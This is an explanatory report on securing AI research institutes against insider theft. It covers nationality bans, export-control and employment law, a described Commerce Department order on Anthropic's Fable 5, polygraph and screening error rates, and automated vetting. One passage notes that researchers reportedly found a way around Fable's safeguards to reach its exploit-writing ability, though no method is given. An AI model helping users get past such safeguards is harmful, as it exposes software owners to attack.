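These rules would treat Anna Keller, the hypothetical German researcher with a summer job in Shenzhen, in different ways. Neither the GATE Act nor ATAS would affect her, because she is an EU citizen, but the GATE Act would exclude a Chinese colleague who had no outside job. Canada's policy would affect her only if the list named her Chinese university. The Dutch bill would screen her if her work fell within its scope, and ETH's questions about funding and past institutions might reveal the Shenzhen job.

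### The case for exclusion

Supporters of a ban can argue that even an honest Chinese scientist may have no choice but to help China's intelligence services. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and Lee and Cotton read it as binding every Chinese citizen, wherever they live. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the Energy Department's science programs from 2017 to 2021, made a similar argument when he urged Congress to extend the ban at the weapons laboratories to the department's other laboratories, according to MeriTalk. Interviews cannot identify someone who has done nothing wrong yet and will act only if a Chinese official asks.

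Legal scholars disagree about how far the law applies abroad, but the argument for exclusion doesn't depend on the answer. A government that can detain a researcher's parents or take away a sister's job can pressure that researcher with or without a statute. US clearance officials already treat foreign relatives as a possible means of pressure, but they have investigators to look into each case, which AI institutes usually lack.

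The 11 senators also wrote in the January letter, published in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), that the Energy Department approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal 2024, more than its counterintelligence office could vet. They argued that vetting would often miss ties to the Communist Party because China hides them. If both claims are right, vetting these visitors individually creates extra work for officials and gives them false confidence.

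A ban also costs little to administer, because a clerk can apply it in minutes by checking a passport. Applicants know the answer before they resign from a job or move their family, whereas someone waiting for an ATAS certificate may not know for months. Because nobody has investigated the applicants, a refusal leaves no finding of suspicion on their records.

### Whom a ban would miss

The exemption for permanent residents is the weakest part of the argument from compulsion. A Chinese scientist with an American green card is still a Chinese citizen, has the same duty under Chinese law and may still have parents in China. If compulsion justified a ban on its own, the ban would have to cover this scientist too. The laboratories would then lose many of their long-serving staff, which is presumably why Congress has not extended it. In practice, the exemption makes immigration status a substitute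 for trust, although a green card does not protect relatives abroad.

Past cases suggest that a ban would stop some thieves and miss others. If the employers of the five convicted insiders had excluded Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean citizens but exempted citizens and permanent residents of their own countries, the rule would have missed Gong, who is also an American citizen, as well as Levandowski and the South Korean professor at KAIST. It might have stopped Linwei Ding at Google and the Chinese researcher at Japan's AIST, depending on their residence status when they were hired. It would also have let in Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer awaiting trial over the recorder at OpenAI. Five cases are too few to estimate what share of thieves a ban would stop, but they show that an institute with a ban would still need access limits and download logs.

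A foreign intelligence service can also adapt to a ban by approaching people whose nationality the institute accepts, such as a citizen with debts or a German with a summer job. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of the most damaging American spies of the late Cold War, were both born in the United States. A ban may even make spies harder to catch if managers assume that everyone who remains is safe.

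An institute that excludes people by nationality will lose talent, though how much is uncertain. More than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, so a ban with the same terms as the GATE Act would mainly affect recent graduates, visitors and newly hired staff. These are the people an institute needs to replace its senior researchers, and they have offers elsewhere. The ban would also exclude Iranian and Russian scientists who left their countries because they opposed their governments.

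Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American AI laboratories can protect national security and keep recruiting abroad if they match vetting to risk. The senators' point about numbers is a serious objection, but it applies mainly to an organization that tries to vet everyone equally. In the example, a nationality ban on joining the institute would apply to all 300 people, including the 228 who never use an unreleased model. Only 12 people need the deepest checks, few enough for the institute to judge each case individually.

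The case for considering nationality is strongest for those 12 posts. If an applicant comes from a country known to coerce researchers' families, and no government will help to investigate, the institute may have no responsible way to grant custody of the weights. It can still offer the person a post that involves only querying the model, and reconsider if circumstances change. This is a much smaller loss than exclusion from the building, but even a rule this narrow needs a legal basis, which an institute often cannot supply itself.

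## What export control and employment law require and forbid

An American institute that denies a foreign researcher access to a company's model weights may be obeying export law or breaking employment law, depending on the researcher's immigration status and what the institute holds. Some export restrictions depend on citizenship, but employment law forbids most other uses of citizenship or national origin, so the institute has to know when export law applies.

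### Exports that never leave the building

Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. That country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons under the regulations. For anyone else, whether the release requires a license depends on the technology and the country. Most technology can be released to a German citizen without a license, but releasing the same material to a Chinese citizen may require one.

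A release has to reveal the technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access or a brief look does not necessarily count. Giving someone a model's weights probably is a release, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the weights and the architecture together are the working model. A person who only sends queries never sees either. At the example institute, the 12 people who can copy weights are therefore in a different legal position from the 60 who can only query.

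Universities seldom need export licenses for their foreign students because the regulations exempt fundamental research. The exemption covers science whose results are ordinarily published, as long as the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A team keeps the exemption if it lets a company check a draft paper for the company's own confidential information, but loses it if the company has a right to suppress the findings.

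An American team that builds a model in order to publish its weights can usually rely on the exemption to share them with foreign students before release. If the team decides that the model is too dangerous to publish, it has probably lost the exemption for the weights, because it no longer intends to publish them. A company's unreleased weights are even harder to bring under the exemption, because the institute received them as confidential material for research and the exemption covers only what research produces. A paper on how the company's model behaves can still be exempt, even if the weights are not.

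An institute does not automatically need a license for work that falls outside the exemption. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of the most advanced models on the Commerce Department's control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. As of mid-2026 no entry on the list had replaced it, so an institute could normally show a company's weights to a foreign employee without a license.

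Query access carries its own legal risk. Khawam and Schnabel argue that some of a model's answers can be controlled technology even if the model is not. A tester who asks an unrestricted model for help with a chemical weapon might receive information that the tester's employer is not legally allowed to release to a foreigner, and nobody can know for certain whether an answer will contain such information until it appears.

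### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the company received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign persons inside and outside the United States, including the company's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

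The government was reacting to a report that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It was concerned that users could access the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Officials used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. Such letters normally concern specific foreign customers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes an export control expert who said Commerce had never used that power before. The other concerns military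 intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian.

The weakest part of the order was its treatment of queries as exports. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. Commerce could respond that people can use enough of a model's answers to train a rival model. But the regulations do not treat the release of compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

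A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Members of Congress had already written to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about what the order meant for other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

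Even after the withdrawal, another letter could arrive just as suddenly for the next model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the withdrawn order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global (2026)).

### If a public institute received one

A similar order could apply to an American institute directly, or it could bar the developer from letting the institute's foreign staff use the model. Suppose 24 of the 72 people at the example institute who work with unreleased models are foreign persons, including 4 of the 12 who can copy weights. The institute would have to lock out all 24 the same day. Unlike Anthropic, which could not do this with its customers, the institute could let the other 48 keep working, but only if it already had an accurate record of each person's status and could close accounts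 individually.

It would also need enough custodians. If eight of the 12 were left, two people could still approve each operation on the weights. If only one were an American citizen or permanent resident, nobody could lawfully work on the file, even to apply a security patch.

Visitors might have to wait longest to regain access. The June 26 exemption covered foreign employees of Anthropic and its partners. A doctoral student whose university pays the stipend might not count as an employee of the institute, so an order with the same wording could leave the student locked out after the staff had returned.

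An institute outside the United States is itself a foreign person, and so is almost everyone who works there. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, would lose all its access under an order on the same terms, however carefully it had vetted its staff.

### A technology control plan

Companies that employ foreigners around controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what, and under what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel list the six elements that Commerce looks for in such a plan. The table applies them to the example institute.

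| Element | What the institute would do |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | The director signs the plan and names an official who can stop anyone's access, including a senior scientist's |
| Physical security | Staff keep the servers that hold the weights in a locked room and escort everyone else who enters |
| Information security | Engineers give each person separate permissions and log both the questions put to a model and its answers |
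| Personnel screening | The security office records everyone's export status, checks names against government lists and looks more closely at the 60 and the 12 |
| Training | Staff learn that a conversation or a shared screen can be an export, and whom to call if an answer looks controlled |
| Self-evaluation | Someone outside the project samples the logs each quarter and tries the accounts of people who have left |

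AI differs most from older industries in logging. An aircraft maker can log who opened an existing drawing, but a model can generate controlled information on request, which a record of opened files would miss. Logging the model's answers deters misuse and gives the institute evidence to show the government if it has to report its own violation. Because these logs also contain dangerous answers, the institute has to guard them nearly as well as the model's weights.

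The plan keeps most people away from controlled material, so the institute has to apply for licenses for only a few, but it does not replace a license. Each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, and the institute must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries see certain technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

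### Substantive contacts and the policy of denial

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a separate set of rules, cover weapons and technical data about them. The State Department administers ITAR and is stricter than Commerce. Section 126.18 applies to foreign companies that already have permission to receive American defense data and employ people from third countries. Nationality alone does not bar these employees from access to the data. The company can rely on a clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include China, Russia and Iran.

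The screening covers:

- regular travel to those countries
- recent or continuing contact with their agents or nationals
- business relationships, a salary or a home there
- continued allegiance to one of them, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion

The regulation presumes that an employee with such contacts is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Anna Keller, the invented German researcher with a paid summer job and an apartment in Shenzhen, would clearly fail this test, while a Chinese-born colleague who left China as a child and has no ties there would pass. This is a better test for an institute than a passport check. Khawam and Schnabel recommend a similar review for people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities.

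However, the test's apparently neutral phrase "contact with nationals" could include a weekly call home. Read literally, it would cover nearly every recent immigrant from China and very few other people. An institute that borrows the test should ask about officials, employers and money, and leave ordinary family contact to the individual judgment that the American clearance guidelines require. It also cannot use section 126.18 to justify a release to its own foreign staff in the United States, because the section was not written for American employers.

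Contacts hardly matter for Chinese nationals, because the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for weapons data. The ITAR also counts every citizenship a person has ever held. Someone who grew up in China and became a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the Commerce rules but still Chinese under the ITAR, unless they are also a US permanent resident. Khawam and Schnabel therefore suggest keeping Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. Most other work with the model can stay open to them.

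### What employers may not do

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by national origin. It makes an exception for jobs subject to a security requirement, such as a clearance, under a federal statute or executive order. The exception does not cover a university's own judgment of who is a security risk.

The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. An employer may not reserve a job for citizens unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. If a private developer asks an institute to keep green-card holders away from the developer's model, the institute cannot use that request as a defense, because a contract with a private developer is not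 a government contract.

People on temporary visas have less protection. An institute can often decline to hire anyone who needs a visa, but if it sponsors Germans and refuses Chinese applicants, it invites a claim of national-origin discrimination. Employers have also faced discrimination claims for going too far to comply with export law. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents while checking their export status. An institute can avoid this by asking everyone offered a particular post whether they are a foreign person under the export rules, and by keeping the answer separate from their right-to-work paperwork.

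California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that buys a report on someone's character or way of life from an outside agency to explain the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. His concern is reasonable if the candidate is working for a foreign service, but candidates who can read the report can also correct it, and the anonymous accusations against Franklin Tao show how unreliable the information in such a file can be. Most of the act's duties concern reports from outside agencies, so an institute can still question applicants and referees itself.

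British law is stricter about nationality in one respect, because the Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race. A British university that rejected all Iranian applicants for a post would be committing direct discrimination. The act allows proportionate measures to safeguard national security. A proportionate rule might cover the few staff responsible for model weights, but probably not everyone in a building.

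The EU's directive on racial equality covers ethnic origin but not differences in treatment based on nationality. Other EU rules protect citizens of member states from nationality discrimination at work, except in some public posts. For an Iranian or Chinese applicant, protection depends heavily on national law and human rights treaties.

Data protection law probably restricts vetting in Europe more than equality law does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, an employer must have a specific purpose for each item it collects and may collect no more than that purpose requires. Consent is seldom a sufficient legal basis, since few employees feel free to refuse. Employers may process criminal records only where the law allows it, and staff can normally ask to see their files, with some exceptions for national security. A European institute could not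 safely ask all its staff for the near-complete life history that the SL5 draft proposes, but it could much more easily defend asking 12 custodians detailed questions.

### Nationality rules in court

The Dutch government lost a discrimination case over its restrictions on Iranian nationals. In 2006 the UN Security Council asked countries to prevent specialized teaching of Iranians that could help Iran's nuclear program. The Netherlands responded in 2008 by barring Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and master's courses unless a minister exempted them. Students and academics of Iranian origin sued and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court upheld those rulings in December 2012 because the UN resolution had left the choice of method to each country, and the government had not justified treating all Iranians as a risk because of their nationality.

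After the ruling, the Netherlands could still protect nuclear knowledge, but the government had to justify the link between a person's nationality and the danger. That is difficult when most people of that nationality pose no danger. The court rejected the rule even though the minister could grant exemptions.

Florida's SB 846, passed in 2023, restricts agreements between public universities and people whose permanent home is in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Syria, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. A state board can approve an agreement if it is valuable to students and does not harm US security. Universities applied the law to teaching jobs for doctoral students.

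Zhipeng Yin, a computer science student, had moved from New York to Miami for one of those jobs, which paid $27,510 a year and covered his tuition. Florida International University then told him the offer was on hold and approval would take several months. When he and two others sued in March 2024, the university still had not asked the board for approval. During the delay, another plaintiff, a professor at the University of Florida, lost a Chinese postdoc, who took a job in Shanghai, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Report and Recommendation on the Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

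The magistrate judge thought the students would probably win on the ground that Florida was intruding on federal power. Federal officials had already checked them for security risks before issuing their visas, and immigration rules treat a teaching assistantship as part of a student's course of study, so the state was repeating a federal decision and might contradict it. He did not think the students were likely to win on equal protection. A district judge agreed in March 2025 and stopped Florida from using the law to block jobs that student visas already allowed (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Order on Report and Recommendation*, 2025).

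Florida appealed, arguing that the visa system itself relies on universities' discretion, which at a state university means the state's discretion (WUSF (2025)). The appeals court later narrowed the order to protect only the plaintiffs, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Yin v. Diaz*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. In November 2025 the same court ruled on a related Florida law that restricts property purchases by Chinese citizens. It found that the challengers were unlikely to show that federal law overrode the state law. That is a bad sign for the plaintiffs in *Yin*, although student visas do not cover property purchases.

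The lower court paused its proceedings in Yin's case in December 2025, and the appeals court scheduled argument for April 29, 2026. The lower court's docket showed no appeal ruling by June 5, 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Yin v. Diaz*). At that point Florida could still apply SB 846 to every student except the plaintiffs. The National Association of Scholars' *Can Florida Ban Chinese Academics from University Employment?* supported the law's aim but argued that a narrower version could have kept most of the protection with less legal risk.

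As a precaution, whichever side wins the Florida case, an institute at an American state university should base any restriction on a developer's confidentiality terms, an export rule or a conflicting job. It should not decide for itself whether a student with a federal visa is a danger to the country. The magistrate judge noted that universities keep their usual discretion over qualifications and experience.

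### Three decisions at the example institute

Anna Keller applies to become one of the 12 custodians. The institute makes her choose between the post and her summer job because it bars custodians from working for any other organization that builds AI models. This is very probably lawful in the United States, because the rule concerns a job she chose and applies equally to everyone with a custodian's access.

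A software engineer born in Iran, who has been an American permanent resident for two years, applies for one of the 60 posts with query access. The personnel office rejects him and writes that export law does not allow Iranians near unreleased models. The rejection is unlawful. A permanent resident is not a foreign person under the export rules, so giving him access would not be a deemed export, and no statute or government contract requires the institute to exclude him. The office's honest mistake about the law would not be a defense.

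A Chinese doctoral student on a student visa already queries unreleased models. Her supervisor wants her to join a test of whether a model can improve the manufacture of advanced chips. A chipmaker has lent the institute unpublished process data for the test, and Commerce requires a license to export that data to China. The fundamental research exemption does not cover the data, because the chipmaker supplied it in confidence. The institute has to apply for a license in her name and, until it receives one, keep her away from the data and any answers that reveal it. She can continue her other work. If the test used missile designs covered by the ITAR, an application would almost certainly fail, and the supervisor would have to give the work to someone else.

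## How often screening is wrong

An institute can obey export and employment law in every case and still suspect the wrong people. If almost nobody in a group is a thief, most of the people a check flags will be innocent, even when the check is fairly accurate.

### Ten spies among 10,000

The base rate is the share of people in a screened group who are what the screening looks for. A false positive is an innocent person whom the check flags, and a missed case is a guilty person who passes. The best-known illustration of how the base rate affects these errors is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The council imagined giving a lie detector test to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and calculated the results for a suspicious setting of the test and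 a lenient one.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

The suspicious setting flags only 16% of innocent employees, but innocent employees are so numerous that those flagged outnumber the eight spies by 200 to one. The lenient setting clears nearly all innocent employees, but also most of the spies. Examiners can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but reducing both would require a more accurate test.

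Passing the lenient test is not very informative either. It lowers the chance that a randomly chosen employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

The same test does far better in a criminal inquiry. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, depending on the setting. Similarly, an institute that knows someone copied a file, and that only four people opened it that week, can trust the results of its checks much more than one that screens everyone without a particular suspicion.

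### What the polygraph review found

A polygraph records signals such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. All concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four simulated screening. In such studies, polygraph tests distinguished liars from truthful people much better than chance, but far from perfectly.

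Screening is harder than investigating a specific incident because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. A researcher who is asked "Have you ever given confidential information to an outsider?" may remember a careless remark at a conference and react strongly, despite having done nothing serious. The council therefore concluded that screening is almost certainly less accurate than specific investigations. The figures in the table assume better accuracy than the council expected in practice, so they overstate how well the polygraph would perform.

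The council also cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others already believe they are guilty. A Chinese-born scientist at an American laboratory could meet both conditions. Some people may be able to learn to beat the test, and a foreign intelligence service has the means and motive to teach them. The test could therefore be least reliable for honest foreign scientists and trained spies, which matters for an institute that recruits worldwide.

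The council judged that Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI from within, could probably have taken three polygraphs in 15 years without being caught before he did considerable damage. False positives also do harm. The council cited a commission on FBI security that described several hundred unresolved polygraph cases at the CIA that left the officers concerned effectively suspended, sometimes for years.

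The review changed policy at the American national laboratories. In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped screening people by polygraph unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A 1988 law bars most private American employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants, but government bodies are exempt.

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviewed studies published since 2003 on the most common type of polygraph test, and found that the quality of the research had hardly changed and the council's conclusions still stood. Supporters of the test claim that it is at least 90% accurate. Even if it were right about 90% of spies and 90% of innocent people, it would catch nine of the ten imaginary spies and flag 999 innocent employees.

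### The arithmetic at the example institute

The suspicious setting can serve as a rough model for other checks. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 at the example institute is a malicious insider, and a check catches 80% of such people and flags 16% of everyone else. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since the council counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. But it may be too low for the 12 people who can copy weights, because a foreign service would have most reason to approach them. The table therefore also shows a base rate ten times higher.

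| Whom the institute screens | Assumed malicious insiders | Innocent people flagged | Insiders caught, on average | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 0.24 | About 1 in 200 |
| The 12 who can copy weights | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 | About 1 in 200 |
| All 300 | 1 in 100 | 48 | 2.4 | About 1 in 21 |
| The 12 who can copy weights | 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.1 | About 1 in 21 |

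A figure below one insider is an average over many institutes. At the lower base rate, ten institutes of this size would together flag about 480 innocent people and catch two or three insiders.

Screening fewer people does not make each result more trustworthy. An innocent custodian of the weights still has a 16% chance of failing, and a custodian who fails is still almost certainly innocent. The council made this point about the FBI security commission's claim that testing only the highest-risk people would minimize false positives.

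The workload, however, falls sharply. If an investigator needs a week for each case, 48 cases take about a year and two take two weeks. With only two cases, the institute can hear both people's explanations, check them and close the cases. With 48, it might leave dozens of staff under suspicion for months. The institute loses fairly little by leaving out the other 288 people, because they cannot copy the weights.

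Raising the base rate tenfold improves the odds about tenfold, but 20 of every 21 flagged people are still innocent. Catching more insiders would help much less. A check that caught all of them, but still flagged 16% of innocent people, would only improve the odds from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 160. An institute that wants more reliable results should focus on reducing false positives.

Errors also accumulate when the institute repeats a check. If a yearly check flagged 16% of innocent people at random, it would flag about seven of the 12 custodians at least once in five years. In practice, the same few people would probably fail each time, perhaps because they have relatives abroad or a common name, and they would have to clear themselves every year.

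A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the institute runs another equally accurate check on everyone the first one flags. About eight innocent people out of the original 300 would still be under suspicion, and the chance that any given suspect was an insider would rise to about 1 in 41. But the two checks together would catch only 64% of insiders. They would do worse overall if they relied on the same faulty record. The council found no serious research on combining polygraphs with other methods, so nobody knows how large the gain would be.

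A doctor who gets a worrying result from a cheap test can usually order a better one. The polygraph has no such follow-up, and the council advised agencies that use it to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. An institute should apply the same rule to its own checks, though it can follow up some of them with better evidence by reading a contract or looking through the download logs.

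### Background checks, references and forms

The evidence on other checks is even thinner, and no comparable error rates appear to exist for most of them.

| Check | What it can establish | What is known about its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Identity, qualifications, past jobs, convictions | Often reliable about facts; no known error rate for finding malicious insiders |
| Reference interview | How colleagues judged the person's conduct | No known error rate; depends on whom the institute asks and how frank they are |
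| Polygraph | Physical reactions to questions | Better than chance on specific incidents; almost certainly worse in screening |
| Automated search | Published affiliations, funding and co-authors | No known error rate; documented mistakes about who funded what |

An accurate background check can still be a poor predictor of what an applicant will do. A university can confirm that an applicant earned a degree, and a court record can confirm a conviction, but neither shows whether the applicant will steal a model. The council raised a similar problem with polygraphs for job applicants, finding no plausible theory of why past drug use, for example, should predict that someone would later reveal secrets. Too few thefts are known to calculate how often background checks miss a thief.

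Reference interviews can reveal conduct that never reaches an official record, such as a habit of sharing passwords. But applicants usually choose referees who like them, a former employer may say little for fear of a lawsuit, and a referee may hold a grudge. The institute can reduce these problems by speaking to at least one supervisor whom the applicant did not suggest. It can also ask about specific events, such as whether the applicant ever broke a rule on handling data, because someone can check those answers, unlike a judgment of the applicant's character.

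The most encouraging figures come from the NIH investigations into undeclared foreign ties. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIH had received allegations about 667 scientists by March 2025 but contacted institutions in only 263 cases. Of 271 such cases counted, NIH found at least one serious violation in 237 and no violation in 8, with 33 reviews still open. A June update (NIH, 2026) gave similar shares.

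These inquiries did so much better than the hypothetical polygraph mainly because the base rate was higher. Undeclared jobs are far more common than spies, and NIH set aside most allegations before it contacted anyone. The "serious violations" were also matters such as undisclosed grants, talent awards and financial interests, so the high success rate doesn't show how well the same method would find thieves.

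### Automated searches

American agencies are turning to software partly because they lack the staff to check researchers' disclosures by hand. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that an inspector general found the Pentagon had two people overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards. Working full time on nothing else, they could have spent about nine minutes a year on each award. About 80% of the Air Force transactions the inspectors sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships.

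In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its AI office to identify tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reported in October that the Transportation Department is also using AI to search for grant applicants' links to potential adversaries.

Software reduces the work only if it flags few people. A tool that flagged 1% of the Pentagon's awards would leave 270 to examine. One that flagged 16% would leave more than 4,300, and two overseers would be tempted to accept its results without checking them.

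The Pentagon told C4ISRNET that it does not normally reveal the criteria or weights it uses to assess threats. Revealing the criteria could help people with something to hide avoid attention. But the Pentagon could publish how many flags turned out to be wrong without revealing how the tool works.

In September 2025 a House committee used AI to help prepare a report alleging that the Pentagon had funded 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives found that the report named a state laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as a Pentagon project because it cited work that the US military had funded. These two errors do not establish an error rate for the 1,400 papers, but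 they show that a search can wrongly count a paper as funded when it only mentions funding.

Matching names causes further errors. Government databases lack shared identifiers for organizations, which makes it harder to match grant recipients with foreign entities of concern, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Strengthening Interagency Collaboration to Prevent Foreign Interference in R&D Funding*. The article summarizes *Research Security* (2024) by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. People are even harder to match. Many Chinese names written with different characters look identical in the Latin alphabet, so a search for Wei Zhang will return papers by many different scientists. A researcher's ORCID, a free personal number that many journals print, can separate some of them.

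Co-authorship is easy to misread even when the name is matched to the right person. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that investigators in the China Initiative had taken co-authorship as evidence of direct contact or shared data, and had mistaken old ties for current ones. He warned that software trained on publication records could repeat both errors. Two of a paper's 50 authors may never have spoken. Publication also takes time, so if Anna Keller, the example institute's invented German researcher, gave up her summer job in Shenzhen, papers naming her Chinese university could keep appearing for another year or two.

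GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* reports that five agencies reviewed more than 28,000 research proposals from small businesses in fiscal 2024 and 2025 and identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks. One example was a researcher who was then a professor in China. That tie is worth asking about, but the agencies' totals do not show how many of the ties would have led to harm, and so do not show how often screening is wrong.

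Most agencies also cannot tell whether innocent people from some groups get flagged more often. Of the five large research funders examined in GAO's *Research Security* (2026), only NIH collected data that could be used to check for discrimination. GAO found racial differences in NIH's investigations that remained after it adjusted for citizenship and year, though it stressed that such differences do not prove discrimination. The Pentagon could not supply comparable data, so it has no obvious way to test a new tool for this kind of error.

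Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who is skeptical of the software and thinks the Pentagon needs more human expertise, still told C4ISRNET that AI should handle laborious work such as comparing the organizations on a disclosure form with government lists. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that screens people for US clearances, was more optimistic. He argued that automation helps analysts find the important cases among many duplicate alerts, but he also wanted people to judge context and intent.

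The example institute needs such a tool less, because in a few weeks one person could read the recent publications of all 72 people who work with unreleased models. If it uses software, a reviewer should open the original paper before anyone questions the researcher. Doing so would have revealed most of the errors above.

### Deterrence

Supporters of the polygraph can accept all these figures and still defend it, because fear of the test may deter people from spying or lead them to confess when they have to take it, even if the test is inaccurate. The council thought this plausible. It knew of many anecdotes about confessions but found no direct scientific evidence of how much polygraphs deter spying.

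Any such effect depends on people believing in the test. The council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that the person believes is a polygraph. An AI institute therefore cannot rely on this effect, because its scientists may well read the research on polygraphs and stop believing in the test.

Staff will eventually stop worrying about the polygraph if nobody loses access after failing it, but if people do lose access, almost all of them will be innocent. The test can also put off honest applicants, who may have offers from companies that don't use it. And officials who trust the polygraph may relax other precautions for people who have passed, which the council considered a danger to security in itself.

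A test at hiring could not have deterred someone like Linwei Ding, who apparently had no plan to steal when he joined Google. Regular retests might deter such a person, but so would knowing that the institute logs every download and that nobody can copy the model weights without a second person. These measures can also stop or expose a thief they don't deter. When a log raises a false alarm, the engineer can usually explain which file they copied and why, whereas someone who fails a polygraph has no comparable way to explain a racing heart.

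## After the first check: visitors, monitoring and departures

Logs and two-person rules work only if an institute knows who has an account and why. Visitors are the easiest people to lose track of, because they often arrive on a professor's invitation without going through the personnel office. Their logins may still work long after they leave.

### How long visitors stay

Digital Science, a research technology company, reported in October 2026 on researchers affiliated with both a US research institution and a "restricted entity". It found that 48.2% of them held the US affiliation for 24 months or less. Between 2016 and 2025, 14,549 researchers had such short affiliations.

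Xueying Han, who wrote the study, examined more than 3 million publications in the company's Dimensions database that acknowledged US federal funding. About 1.9 million researchers listed a US affiliation on these publications. Han compared researchers' affiliations with lists of restricted organizations kept by US and allied government agencies, though the company's announcement does not name the lists. Governments list organizations for reasons ranging from weapons research to sanctions, so this method may treat a cancer specialist at a listed university the same as a missile engineer.

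The study's most useful finding for an institute is that a disclosure form asking only about current posts can miss the university a researcher came from, because a researcher's official affiliation during a US appointment is normally the host institution. An institute can fix this by asking visitors where they have worked in the past five years and where they will go next.

The 48.2% figure is harder to interpret because the announcement includes no comparable figure for researchers without restricted ties. Postdocs and visiting students from any country often stay for only a year or two, so ordinary academic careers could explain much of it. Publications are also a rough measure of how long someone stayed. A visitor who published nothing would not appear in the data, and one who stayed for four years but published in only one of them might look like a short-term visitor.

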